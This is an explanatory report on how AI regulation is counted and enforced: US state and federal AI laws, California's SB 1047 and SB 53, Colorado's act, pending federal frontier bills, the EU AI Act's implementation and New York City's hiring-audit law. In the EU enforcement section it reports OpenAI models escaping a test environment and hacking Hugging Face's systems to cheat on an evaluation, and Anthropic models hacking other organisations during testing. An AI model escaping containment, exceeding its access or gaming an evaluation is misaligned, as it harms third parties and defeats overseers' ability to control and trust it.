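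The total can also stay nearly the same when policy changes direction. The AI Index recorded 59 federal AI regulations in 2024, Biden's last full year in office, and 58 in 2025. The 2025 figure includes executive orders, among them Trump's order to remove barriers to AI, as well as an export rule on chips and model weights that his administration rescinded in May 2025.

### Did states really pass more laws in 2025?

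The legislative calendar can explain all of the rise from 131 state AI laws in 2024 to 150 in 2025. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. These four states enacted about 31 AI laws in 2025, based on a comparison of the state totals in the two editions of the AI Index. If they enacted none in 2024, the total for the other 46 states fell from 131 to about 119.

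MultiState's total rose from 99 to 145, too large an increase for the legislative calendar alone to explain. The AI Index total tripled between 2023 and 2025, and because both are odd-numbered years, the calendar doesn't explain this longer-term growth.

### From introduction to enforcement

The table follows AI bills from introduction to enforcement, with figures from Stanford HAI for Congress and from MultiState for the states.

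| Stage | Congress, 2024 | State legislatures, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 221 | 1,208 |
| Passed by the legislature | 4 | No separate figure |
| Signed or otherwise enacted | No separate figure | 145 |
| In force | No figure | No figure |
| Enforced | No figure | No figure |

About 1.8% of the AI bills in Congress passed, compared with 12% of those in the states. The state rate is not unusual, since fewer than 15% of all state bills become law on average.

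These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. MultiState counted 107 AI bills in Congress in 2024, less than half of Stanford's figure. Four laws out of 107 would be a success rate of 3.7%. For the states in 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies. The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 private-sector bills, up from 86 in 2023, according to the IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026).

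Legislative procedure also distorts the rates. New York legislators often introduce two copies of a bill, one in each chamber. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts both copies as introduced but only one law as enacted, which makes the success rate look lower. Another 23 states let bills from 2025 carry over into 2026, so some bills that had not passed by December 2025 could still become law.

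The text of a stalled AI bill can still become law if its sponsor puts it into one of the much larger spending or defence acts that Congress has to pass every year. The Congressional Research Service found that nearly half of the enacted AI measures were provisions in such acts. Trackers that count whole acts miss most of this activity, because they count an act with ten AI provisions as one law.

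A bill that passes the legislature can still be vetoed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a Virginia bill on algorithmic discrimination in 2025. Even a signed law may not take effect on time. In 2024, a federal judge blocked a California law on election deepfakes two weeks after Newsom signed it. Another California law's requirements for platforms that host generative AI systems do not begin until 2027.

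None of these trackers counts investigations, fines or court cases under the laws it lists, so their totals measure legislative output and show almost nothing about implementation.

### How can the count rise while duties fall?

Suppose a state passes two AI laws in one year and five in the next.

| Year | Law | Companies covered | Duties per company | Binding | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
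| 1 | Notice, bias tests and appeals in hiring | 200 | 3 | Yes | $20,000 |
| 1 | Incident reports from AI developers | 10 | 1 | Yes | $100,000 |
| 2 | Guidelines for testing AI products | 500 | 1 | No | None |
| 2 | Notice that a chatbot is not human | 40 | 1 | Yes | $1,000 |
| 2 | Ban on making sexual deepfakes | None | None | Yes, for individuals | Prison |
| 2 | Committee to study AI | None | None | No | None |
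| 2 | One-year delay of the hiring law | 200 | 3 suspended | Yes | None |

The number of laws rises from two to five. Weighting them by scope means multiplying the number of companies by the number of duties. The measure can also account for legal force by leaving out non-binding duties, and for penalties by multiplying each remaining duty by its maximum fine.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
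| Laws | 2 | 5 |
| Company duties, including voluntary ones | 610 | 540 |
| Binding company duties | 610 | 40 |
| Total fines if every company broke every duty once | $13 million | $40,000 |

The delay makes the second year look even weaker. It suspends 600 duties from the first year, so the state ends the second year with 560 fewer active duties than if it had passed nothing that year.

Weighting corrects the raw count, but it requires judgements about what matters. The deepfake ban scores zero because it binds individuals rather than companies, yet it could be the most valuable to victims of the seven laws. The hiring law creates 60 times as many duties as the incident law, but someone worried about severe harm might still prefer the incident law. Fines are also an imperfect weight, because a small fine that a regulator collects may change more behaviour than a large one that nobody expects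 to pay.

Enacted laws vary just as much. MultiState had recorded 136 state AI laws for 2025 by 21 November. Of these, 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 placed duties only on public bodies, 26 contained no mandates, and 26 placed specific duties on private developers or on businesses that use AI. MultiState classified only five of the last group as broad, and one of those five only extended the life of an existing Utah law. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives a year-end total of 144 laws, of which 28 had private-sector mandates, almost the same proportion as in November.

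The content of the laws changed too. The Future of Privacy Forum found that states moved from requirements such as impact assessments towards disclosure, and that no state passed a law as broad as Colorado's. Texas considered one, but its legislature removed most of the private-sector duties before passing it. The totals make 2025 look like a record year for AI regulation, but they don't show this shift.

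### California's two frontier bills

California is the clearest example of the difference between counting laws and comparing the duties in each bill. Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so only SB 53, enacted in 2025, added to the total.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Those that spend over $100 million on computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Those with annual revenue over $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations |
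| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one |
| Release | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
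| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing power, ten times the limit in SB 53. The largest loss for people who worry about severe harm was SB 1047's ban on release, which would have limited what developers could do. SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe and follow limits they choose themselves.

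SB 53 still goes beyond transparency because it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This makes a promise that was voluntary under the Seoul commitments enforceable in California. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it.

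People who judge laws by their effect on innovation can reasonably prefer SB 53. Stanford HAI reports that critics of SB 1047 considered it too restrictive and feared it would hold back open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Developers cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded, but the final text of SB 1047 only required them to be able to shut down copies they controlled. SB 53 avoids the issue by having no shutdown requirement.

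New York's RAISE Act was similarly narrowed. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after she and legislators agreed to lower the limits to $1 million and $3 million. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as California's does, but its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, the same as in SB 1047.

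Requirements for outside audits returned in 2026, when Illinois legislators passed a frontier bill that would mandate them yearly, as Brennen reported in July. The audits would begin in 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed this one. It described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

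### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law shows that a bill can be signed without its requirements taking effect. The 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, housing and medical care. Companies would have had to carry out regular impact assessments, and people would have been able to correct or appeal decisions made with AI.

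| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The governor signs the act, with its main duties due to begin in February 2026 |
| 2025 | Legislators fail to agree on a narrower version and delay the duties to 30 June 2026 |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal magistrate judge halts enforcement |
| By July 2026 | Legislators have significantly reduced the act's scope |

The source for the April order is *AI State Legislation*, an anonymous online tracker. It also reports that the state's attorney general had agreed not to enforce the law or begin making rules under it until the legislative session ended. The original duties therefore never applied to anyone.

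The AI Index still includes the act in its total for 2024. A law that only delays another law can also be counted as a new AI law in a keyword search if it contains the right phrase. The Future of Privacy Forum avoids this by excluding laws that only change an earlier law's effective date.

By the rights standard, the narrowing of Colorado's act was a serious setback, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. But states passed narrower protections that year, including at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI. A broad law can cover harms that legislators have not thought of, but it gives more industries a reason to oppose it. The insurance laws may protect more people than a broad law that does not take effect, although they don't cover employers or landlords.

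### What has Congress passed?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is the best-known federal law to deal directly with harm from AI-generated content. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process.

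The act covers a narrow subject but has strong legal force, since it combines criminal penalties with a duty on companies. It places no duties on the developers of the models that people use to make the images. It would therefore carry no weight in a measure of rules for frontier developers, but it would rank above most other federal AI laws in a measure of protection for victims of image abuse.

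Congress had an easier task with sexual deepfakes than with frontier AI. Many states had already passed laws on them, giving Congress examples to follow, and few people were willing to defend the conduct. Agreement on a clear harm is weak evidence that Congress can agree on uncertain risks or on who should bear the cost of reducing them.

### Attempts to bar state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again later that year with the annual defence bill, but failed. Another bill in the same Congress would combine a national AI framework with a temporary moratorium on certain state laws, according to AIP's *Federal Science Bill Tracker*.

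Companies only have to comply with bills that become law. The more than 1,000 state AI bills introduced in 2025, which supporters of federal rules often cite as evidence of an unmanageable patchwork, therefore greatly overstate the problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's count of 20 bills or MultiState's count of 28 laws with private-sector mandates is a better starting point. Neither count measures whether the laws conflict, which can make even a few of them expensive to follow.

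The moratorium may have influenced states without becoming law. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws that year, down from 39 states and 121 laws at the same point in 2025. Brennen suggests that federal pressure, including Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, may have reduced the number of states that acted.

The legislative calendar is at least as good an explanation for the fall in the number of laws. By Stanford's count, the four states without regular sessions in even-numbered years enacted about 31 AI laws in 2025, more than twice the drop of 12. They could also account for four of the ten missing states. Ten other states that had not yet enacted an AI law in 2026 were still in session in July.

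There is somewhat better evidence that federal pressure affected the subjects of state laws. In his order, Trump said the federal government should not override state laws on child safety or data centres, and states were active on both in 2026. Fourteen states, eight of them under full Republican control, passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, up from two in 2025. However, Brennen notes that these subjects would probably have attracted attention without the order. Lawsuits over suicides that families linked to chatbots had already pressured legislators.

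### The proposals before Congress in December 2026

In September 2026, a federal law on frontier AI still looked unlikely. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no timetable for a vote on any of three Senate proposals: Kennedy's bill, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described consensus as elusive and said Trump still opposed regulation.

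By 4 December there were several more detailed proposals for regulating frontier developers.

| Proposal | Stage | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Government evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Newly introduced | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm that models cause to third parties |
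| Anthropic's bill | Confidential draft, leaked in October | Government can block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe is imminent |

The first three would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain. The SAFE AI draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft the weakest of the four, and it would not have required evaluators to be licensed.

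The proposals also differ on whether to override state law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with a summary saying it would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version from Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, does not override stronger state laws, and neither do the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI draft. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some of them, but the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

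None of the four proposals is law, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A count of introduced bills would include only the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, because the other two are a discussion draft and a company's leaked text. The count also would not show the most important change in the FRONTIER Act, because a bill can keep its name even when a revision reverses its effect on state law.

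### Do failed bills count as progress?

A failed bill is not an output because it creates no duty, institution or promise. But legislators may reuse its text, so a bill that fails in one state can shape a law in another. The ACLU (2026) and researchers at Brown University analysed 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025 and found that proposals often contain language borrowed and refined from other proposals.

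SB 1047 is the strongest candidate for this kind of credit. Its sponsor returned with SB 53 within months, and the expert study Newsom commissioned after his veto supported several of the new bill's ideas. The Future of Privacy Forum describes both SB 53 and the RAISE Act as building on SB 1047 with a narrower scope. Of the six duties compared above, SB 53 kept the safety plan, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in some form. The fight over SB 1047 may also have made these duties seem moderate to companies that had feared a ban on release.

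The case against giving SB 1047 much credit is that its defeat may have lowered expectations. The duties that disappeared, namely the release ban, the shutdown requirement and outside audits, were the ones most likely to constrain a developer that did not want to be careful. New York then reduced its fines and moved closer to California's law. If Wiener had proposed something like SB 53 in 2024, California might have had the same rules a year earlier. Someone who thinks even SB 53 is unnecessary would instead consider SB 1047's influence harmful.

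The weaker settlement has not lasted. Illinois legislators brought back audits, and members of Congress are proposing powers to block models. SB 1047 does not account for all of this, because models became much more capable in the two years after the veto and the security incidents of 2026 gave legislators new reasons to act.

SB 1047 also might not have survived if Newsom had signed it. Colorado's governor signed a broad law the same year, and the state delayed and narrowed it before its duties began. SB 1047 could have met the same resistance from companies and the federal government. On balance, it seems to have helped produce SB 53, though SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047's supporters wanted. Most failed bills cannot be linked to a later law in this way. More than 1,000 state AI bills introduced in 2025 did not become law that year, and a tracker should credit one of them only if it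 can identify a later law that used the bill's text or ideas.

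## Is the EU AI Act being put into effect?

The EU AI Act is a broad AI statute of a kind the US Congress has not passed. According to Adams and colleagues, it accounts for about two thirds of the recent gains in enforceable rules in the Global Index on Responsible AI, so much of the progress in that index depends on whether authorities carry the Act out.

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act is partly in effect. Its first bans and its duties for developers of general-purpose models apply, and the European Commission has begun to question companies. But the main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, and most EU countries were late in naming the authorities that will enforce them.

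### The risk tiers

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes how the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk.

| Level | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring | Banned |
| High | Software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring |
| Transparency | Chatbots and deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
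| Minimal | Spam filters | Almost no duties |

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers must document these models and follow copyright law. If a model poses "systemic" risks, for example to public security, its developer must also evaluate it and assess those risks.

National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Each country needs a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

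### What did the 2026 amendment change?

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages over the following three years. The Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

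| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
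| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The law firm Steptoe points out that the amendment did not suspend the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers did soften one duty that had applied since February 2025. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide, is therefore not quite right to claim that nothing already in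 force was rolled back.

The delay could also let more systems avoid the high-risk rules indefinitely. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies those rules to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without ever meeting the rules, as long as it makes no such change. Under the old timetable, the exemption would have covered only systems that reached the market before August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

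Other changes made the Act stricter. The new ban on sexual images covers systems built to produce them, as well as any system that foreseeably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. It therefore applies to developers, unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States.

The amendment also moved some enforcement from national authorities to the AI Office, which now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For those systems, its officials can enter business premises, seal records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. Delays by national authorities therefore affect the supervision of ChatGPT less than that of hiring software from a small company.

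### Measuring capacity

Few of the Act's effects on people are visible yet, so most available indicators measure whether authorities can enforce it and whether they have started.

| Indicator | Latest public value | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities | 9 of 27 countries had named both types by 17 June 2026 | Whether they have enough staff, money and expertise |
| AI Office staff | More than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit | Whether they can evaluate a frontier model |
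| AI Office budget | The law requires "adequate resources" but sets no sum | How much money is available for enforcement |
| Technical standards | Late, with no official count in the amendment | Whether systems that follow them are safer |
| Signatories of the code for general-purpose models | About two dozen at its launch in 2025 | Whether they follow it |
| Information requests | First sent on 24 August 2026 | Whether the answers are accurate or lead to action |
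| Formal investigations | None publicly confirmed by late November 2026 | What officials are examining in private |
| Fines | None made public by late November 2026 | Whether companies comply |

### National authorities

Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name both authorities. The Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that nine had done so, 12 had named one or published plans, and six had done neither. The nine are a third of the member states but have about a fifth of the EU's population, because Italy is the only large country among them. Germany's government had approved a draft law, but parliament had not passed it.

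The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* gives almost the same total, but for a different set of countries. In March 2026 it listed eight national contact points, three of them awaiting a final national decision. Only five of those countries are among the Institute's nine. The Commission's list omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, and included Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, which had not finished naming both authorities. The two counts measure slightly different things, so their similar totals do not confirm each other.

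Denmark shows how uncertain a single entry can be. The Institute lists it as complete because of a law that took effect in August 2025. A year later, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that the country had not yet appointed a national supervisor. The two accounts may differ because the law did not cover the transparency duties that had just begun.

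Naming an authority is a useful indicator because much of the Act cannot work without one. For example, people can complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach only if their country has one. But the count is a poor measure of capacity. Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities and Cyprus named one, and either arrangement could work well or badly. Better indicators would be how many staff work mainly on the Act, how many systems they have checked and how many complaints they have resolved. The authorities must report to the Commission every year, so the Commission could publish comparable figures.

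### The AI Office

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they count different groups. The Commission planned for more than 140 people when the Office began work in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About six months before duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, put the number of staff at around 85, about 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act.

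Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, more recently told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The Commission's description of the Office puts the number at more than 125. By Virkkunen's count, the Office has reached its planned size, though later than intended.

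Reports of new recruits need the same care. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, July 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) reported that the safety and compliance units had 71 people between them and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts during 2027. The 38 recruits and the 40 posts may be largely the same, in which case most of the "new team" had not started work.

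It is hard to tell how many people would be enough. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The two units would have about 111 after the planned recruitment, and some of those people probably work on other parts of the Act.

Headcount is also a weak measure of technical ability. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which is encouraging, but the number of models the unit has tested itself would be better evidence.

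The Office's budget is harder to follow because the Office is part of a Commission department, not a separate agency. The amendment entitles it to adequate resources but specifies no sum or minimum number of staff, so it is hard to check whether the EU has provided enough.

### Standards and codes of practice

Technical standards turn the Act's general duties into steps that an engineer can follow. If a company follows a standard that the EU has recognised, authorities presume that the company meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without standards, a company has to work out for itself what a requirement such as adequate human oversight means, and may learn only later that a regulator disagrees.

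The amendment's introduction acknowledges that the standards are late and that the delay made compliance more burdensome than expected, but it does not give the number finished. The most useful count would include only standards that the EU has officially recognised, because a draft does not give a company the same legal protection. Even a complete set would be evidence only of preparation, since a standard can be poor even if companies fully comply with it.

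Developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. About two dozen companies had signed it by August 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Whether a company signed is weak evidence of whether it complies, because the Act also binds companies that refused, such as Meta.

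A separate code covers the labelling of AI-generated content, and more than 180 organisations had signed it by August 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The two totals are not comparable, because far more organisations publish AI-generated content than develop general-purpose models.

### Questions but no fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

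The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office called each one a "simple request for information". Under the amended rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. If the same is true for models, the Office began with its mildest tool. A count of requests should therefore separate mandatory requests from voluntary ones.

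The first serious test came from incidents just before these powers took effect. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post.

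Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission's known steps are milder than a formal proceeding. By November, it had asked the companies for more details on how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. An open letter from three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

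The Commission may have had good reasons for asking questions and going no further. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it may not cover an escape from a test. The lack of a fine therefore does not prove that OpenAI complied, as the company might have broken the rules or done something they do not cover.

An absence of fines is informative only if outsiders know how thoroughly the regulator checked for breaches. Suppose officials examine three randomly chosen companies, using checks that would detect any breach, and find none. There would be a 5% chance of that result even if 63% of all companies were breaking the rules (0.37^3). If officials examined 60 companies instead, finding no breaches would be about as likely if only 5% of all companies were breaking the rules (0.95^60). The absence of fines would then be fairly good evidence of compliance.

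Without naming any company, the Commission could publish how many requests it sent, how many models it evaluated and how many cases it closed.

### Was the delay a repair or a retreat?

The case for calling the delay a repair is that the original schedule had become unworkable. Companies lacked finished standards, and many countries lacked the bodies that would approve assessors and answer questions. If the high-risk duties had begun in August 2026, careful companies might have spent a lot of money on the wrong measures, and many countries would have done little to enforce the duties against careless ones. Lawmakers also added bans and gave the AI Office new powers, which suggests that weakening the Act was not their only aim.

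Critics see a retreat because governments missed their own deadline and then used the resulting lack of authorities as a reason to postpone companies' duties. EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), from 31 civil society organisations, had already accused the Commission of encouraging countries to miss their deadlines. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

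The amendment itself contains some evidence of industry influence. In it, lawmakers justify the weaker literacy duty partly by citing the experience of "stakeholders" and the burden on smaller companies. That burden may be real, but the delay in standards does not explain why lawmakers changed this duty permanently.

The evidence that pressure from the United States caused the delay is weaker. Such pressure is plausible, because President Trump opposes international AI regulation and large EU fines on American technology companies have annoyed him. But if it had been the main cause, one would expect the EU to have also delayed the rules on general-purpose models, which most directly affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The EU kept those rules on schedule, and the rules it postponed also apply to many European companies that sell or use high-risk systems.

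Postponing the high-risk duties seems more like a repair, while weakening the literacy duty seems more like a retreat. Either way, the protections will not apply to someone whom hiring software rejects before December 2027. If countries name their authorities, standards bodies finish their work and the duties begin on time, the delay will look like a repair. A second postponement for the same reasons would suggest that many governments do not want the duties to begin.

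### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

The same indicators mean different things in countries with different kinds of rules. South Korea's comprehensive statute, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. An absence of fines in 2026 therefore can't be used to judge whether Korean companies comply.

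Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties for private companies. It relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, as Prabhakar and colleagues explain. Since there will be no fines to count, an observer should count the government's requests and check whether companies changed anything in response. Publicity may influence companies that care about their reputation, but the Act gives the government little power over others.

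The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and relies on existing sector regulators. Its AI Security Institute studies and tests frontier models, but it cannot demand access to a model, fine a developer or stop a release. The government gave the institute's forerunner £100 million in 2023. Arguing for a larger AI Office, Voss put the institute's staff at more than 150 and concluded that the UK had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. He was comparing the whole institute with about 30 of the 85 people who then worked at the AI Office. The institute was less than twice as large as the whole Office.

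Access to models is a better measure of the institute's capacity than its size. Developers were slow to give the access they had promised at Bletchley, but in late 2024 the institute and the US AI Safety Institute jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Developers can withdraw this access at any time, whereas a developer that refuses to give the EU's AI Office access to a model on the European market risks a fine.

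## Have early AI rules changed conduct or reduced harm?

Few AI rules have applied for long enough to study their effects. Colorado's original duties never took effect, and the EU's main duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. One of the best-studied rules is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and requires employers to have certain hiring software checked for bias. Some employers have published audits because of it, but nobody has shown that it reduced discrimination.

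### What New York's hiring law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must:

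- hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races
- post a summary of the results on its website
- tell candidates that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with the law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

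Supporters expected the law to work through publicity. Job seekers could avoid employers that used biased tools, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer ones.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents as job seekers might. In October and November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the findings and asked employers about anything the students had missed.

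| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such openings | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and only some involve a breach, so we can't conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law. The answers in the second column follow from the terms of the law.

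| Possible reason | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use a covered tool | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No |
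| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, because the summary must be conspicuous |

The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, which nobody outside the companies knows. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used such tools, but only 6% if 300 did. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm that an employer complied but not that it failed to comply.

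The city's definition makes the problem worse because it depends on how an employer uses a tool. Two employers could run identical software and have different duties because one gives the score more weight. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

One company's answer is direct evidence of changed conduct. It said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on what the company did instead. Human recruiters can discriminate too, and no law requires employers to publish their recruiters' impact ratios.

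The students' experience also casts doubt on whether job seekers would use the information. In their unsuccessful searches for a notice or an audit, the students often clicked through 17 or more pages. None of the published audits explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### What do the published audits show?

The early results may make the tools look fairer than they were. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violated that rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

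Those clients had a reason not to publish, and it was strongest for employers with the worst results. A low ratio could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the fine for publishing nothing. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, and only if the city found it.

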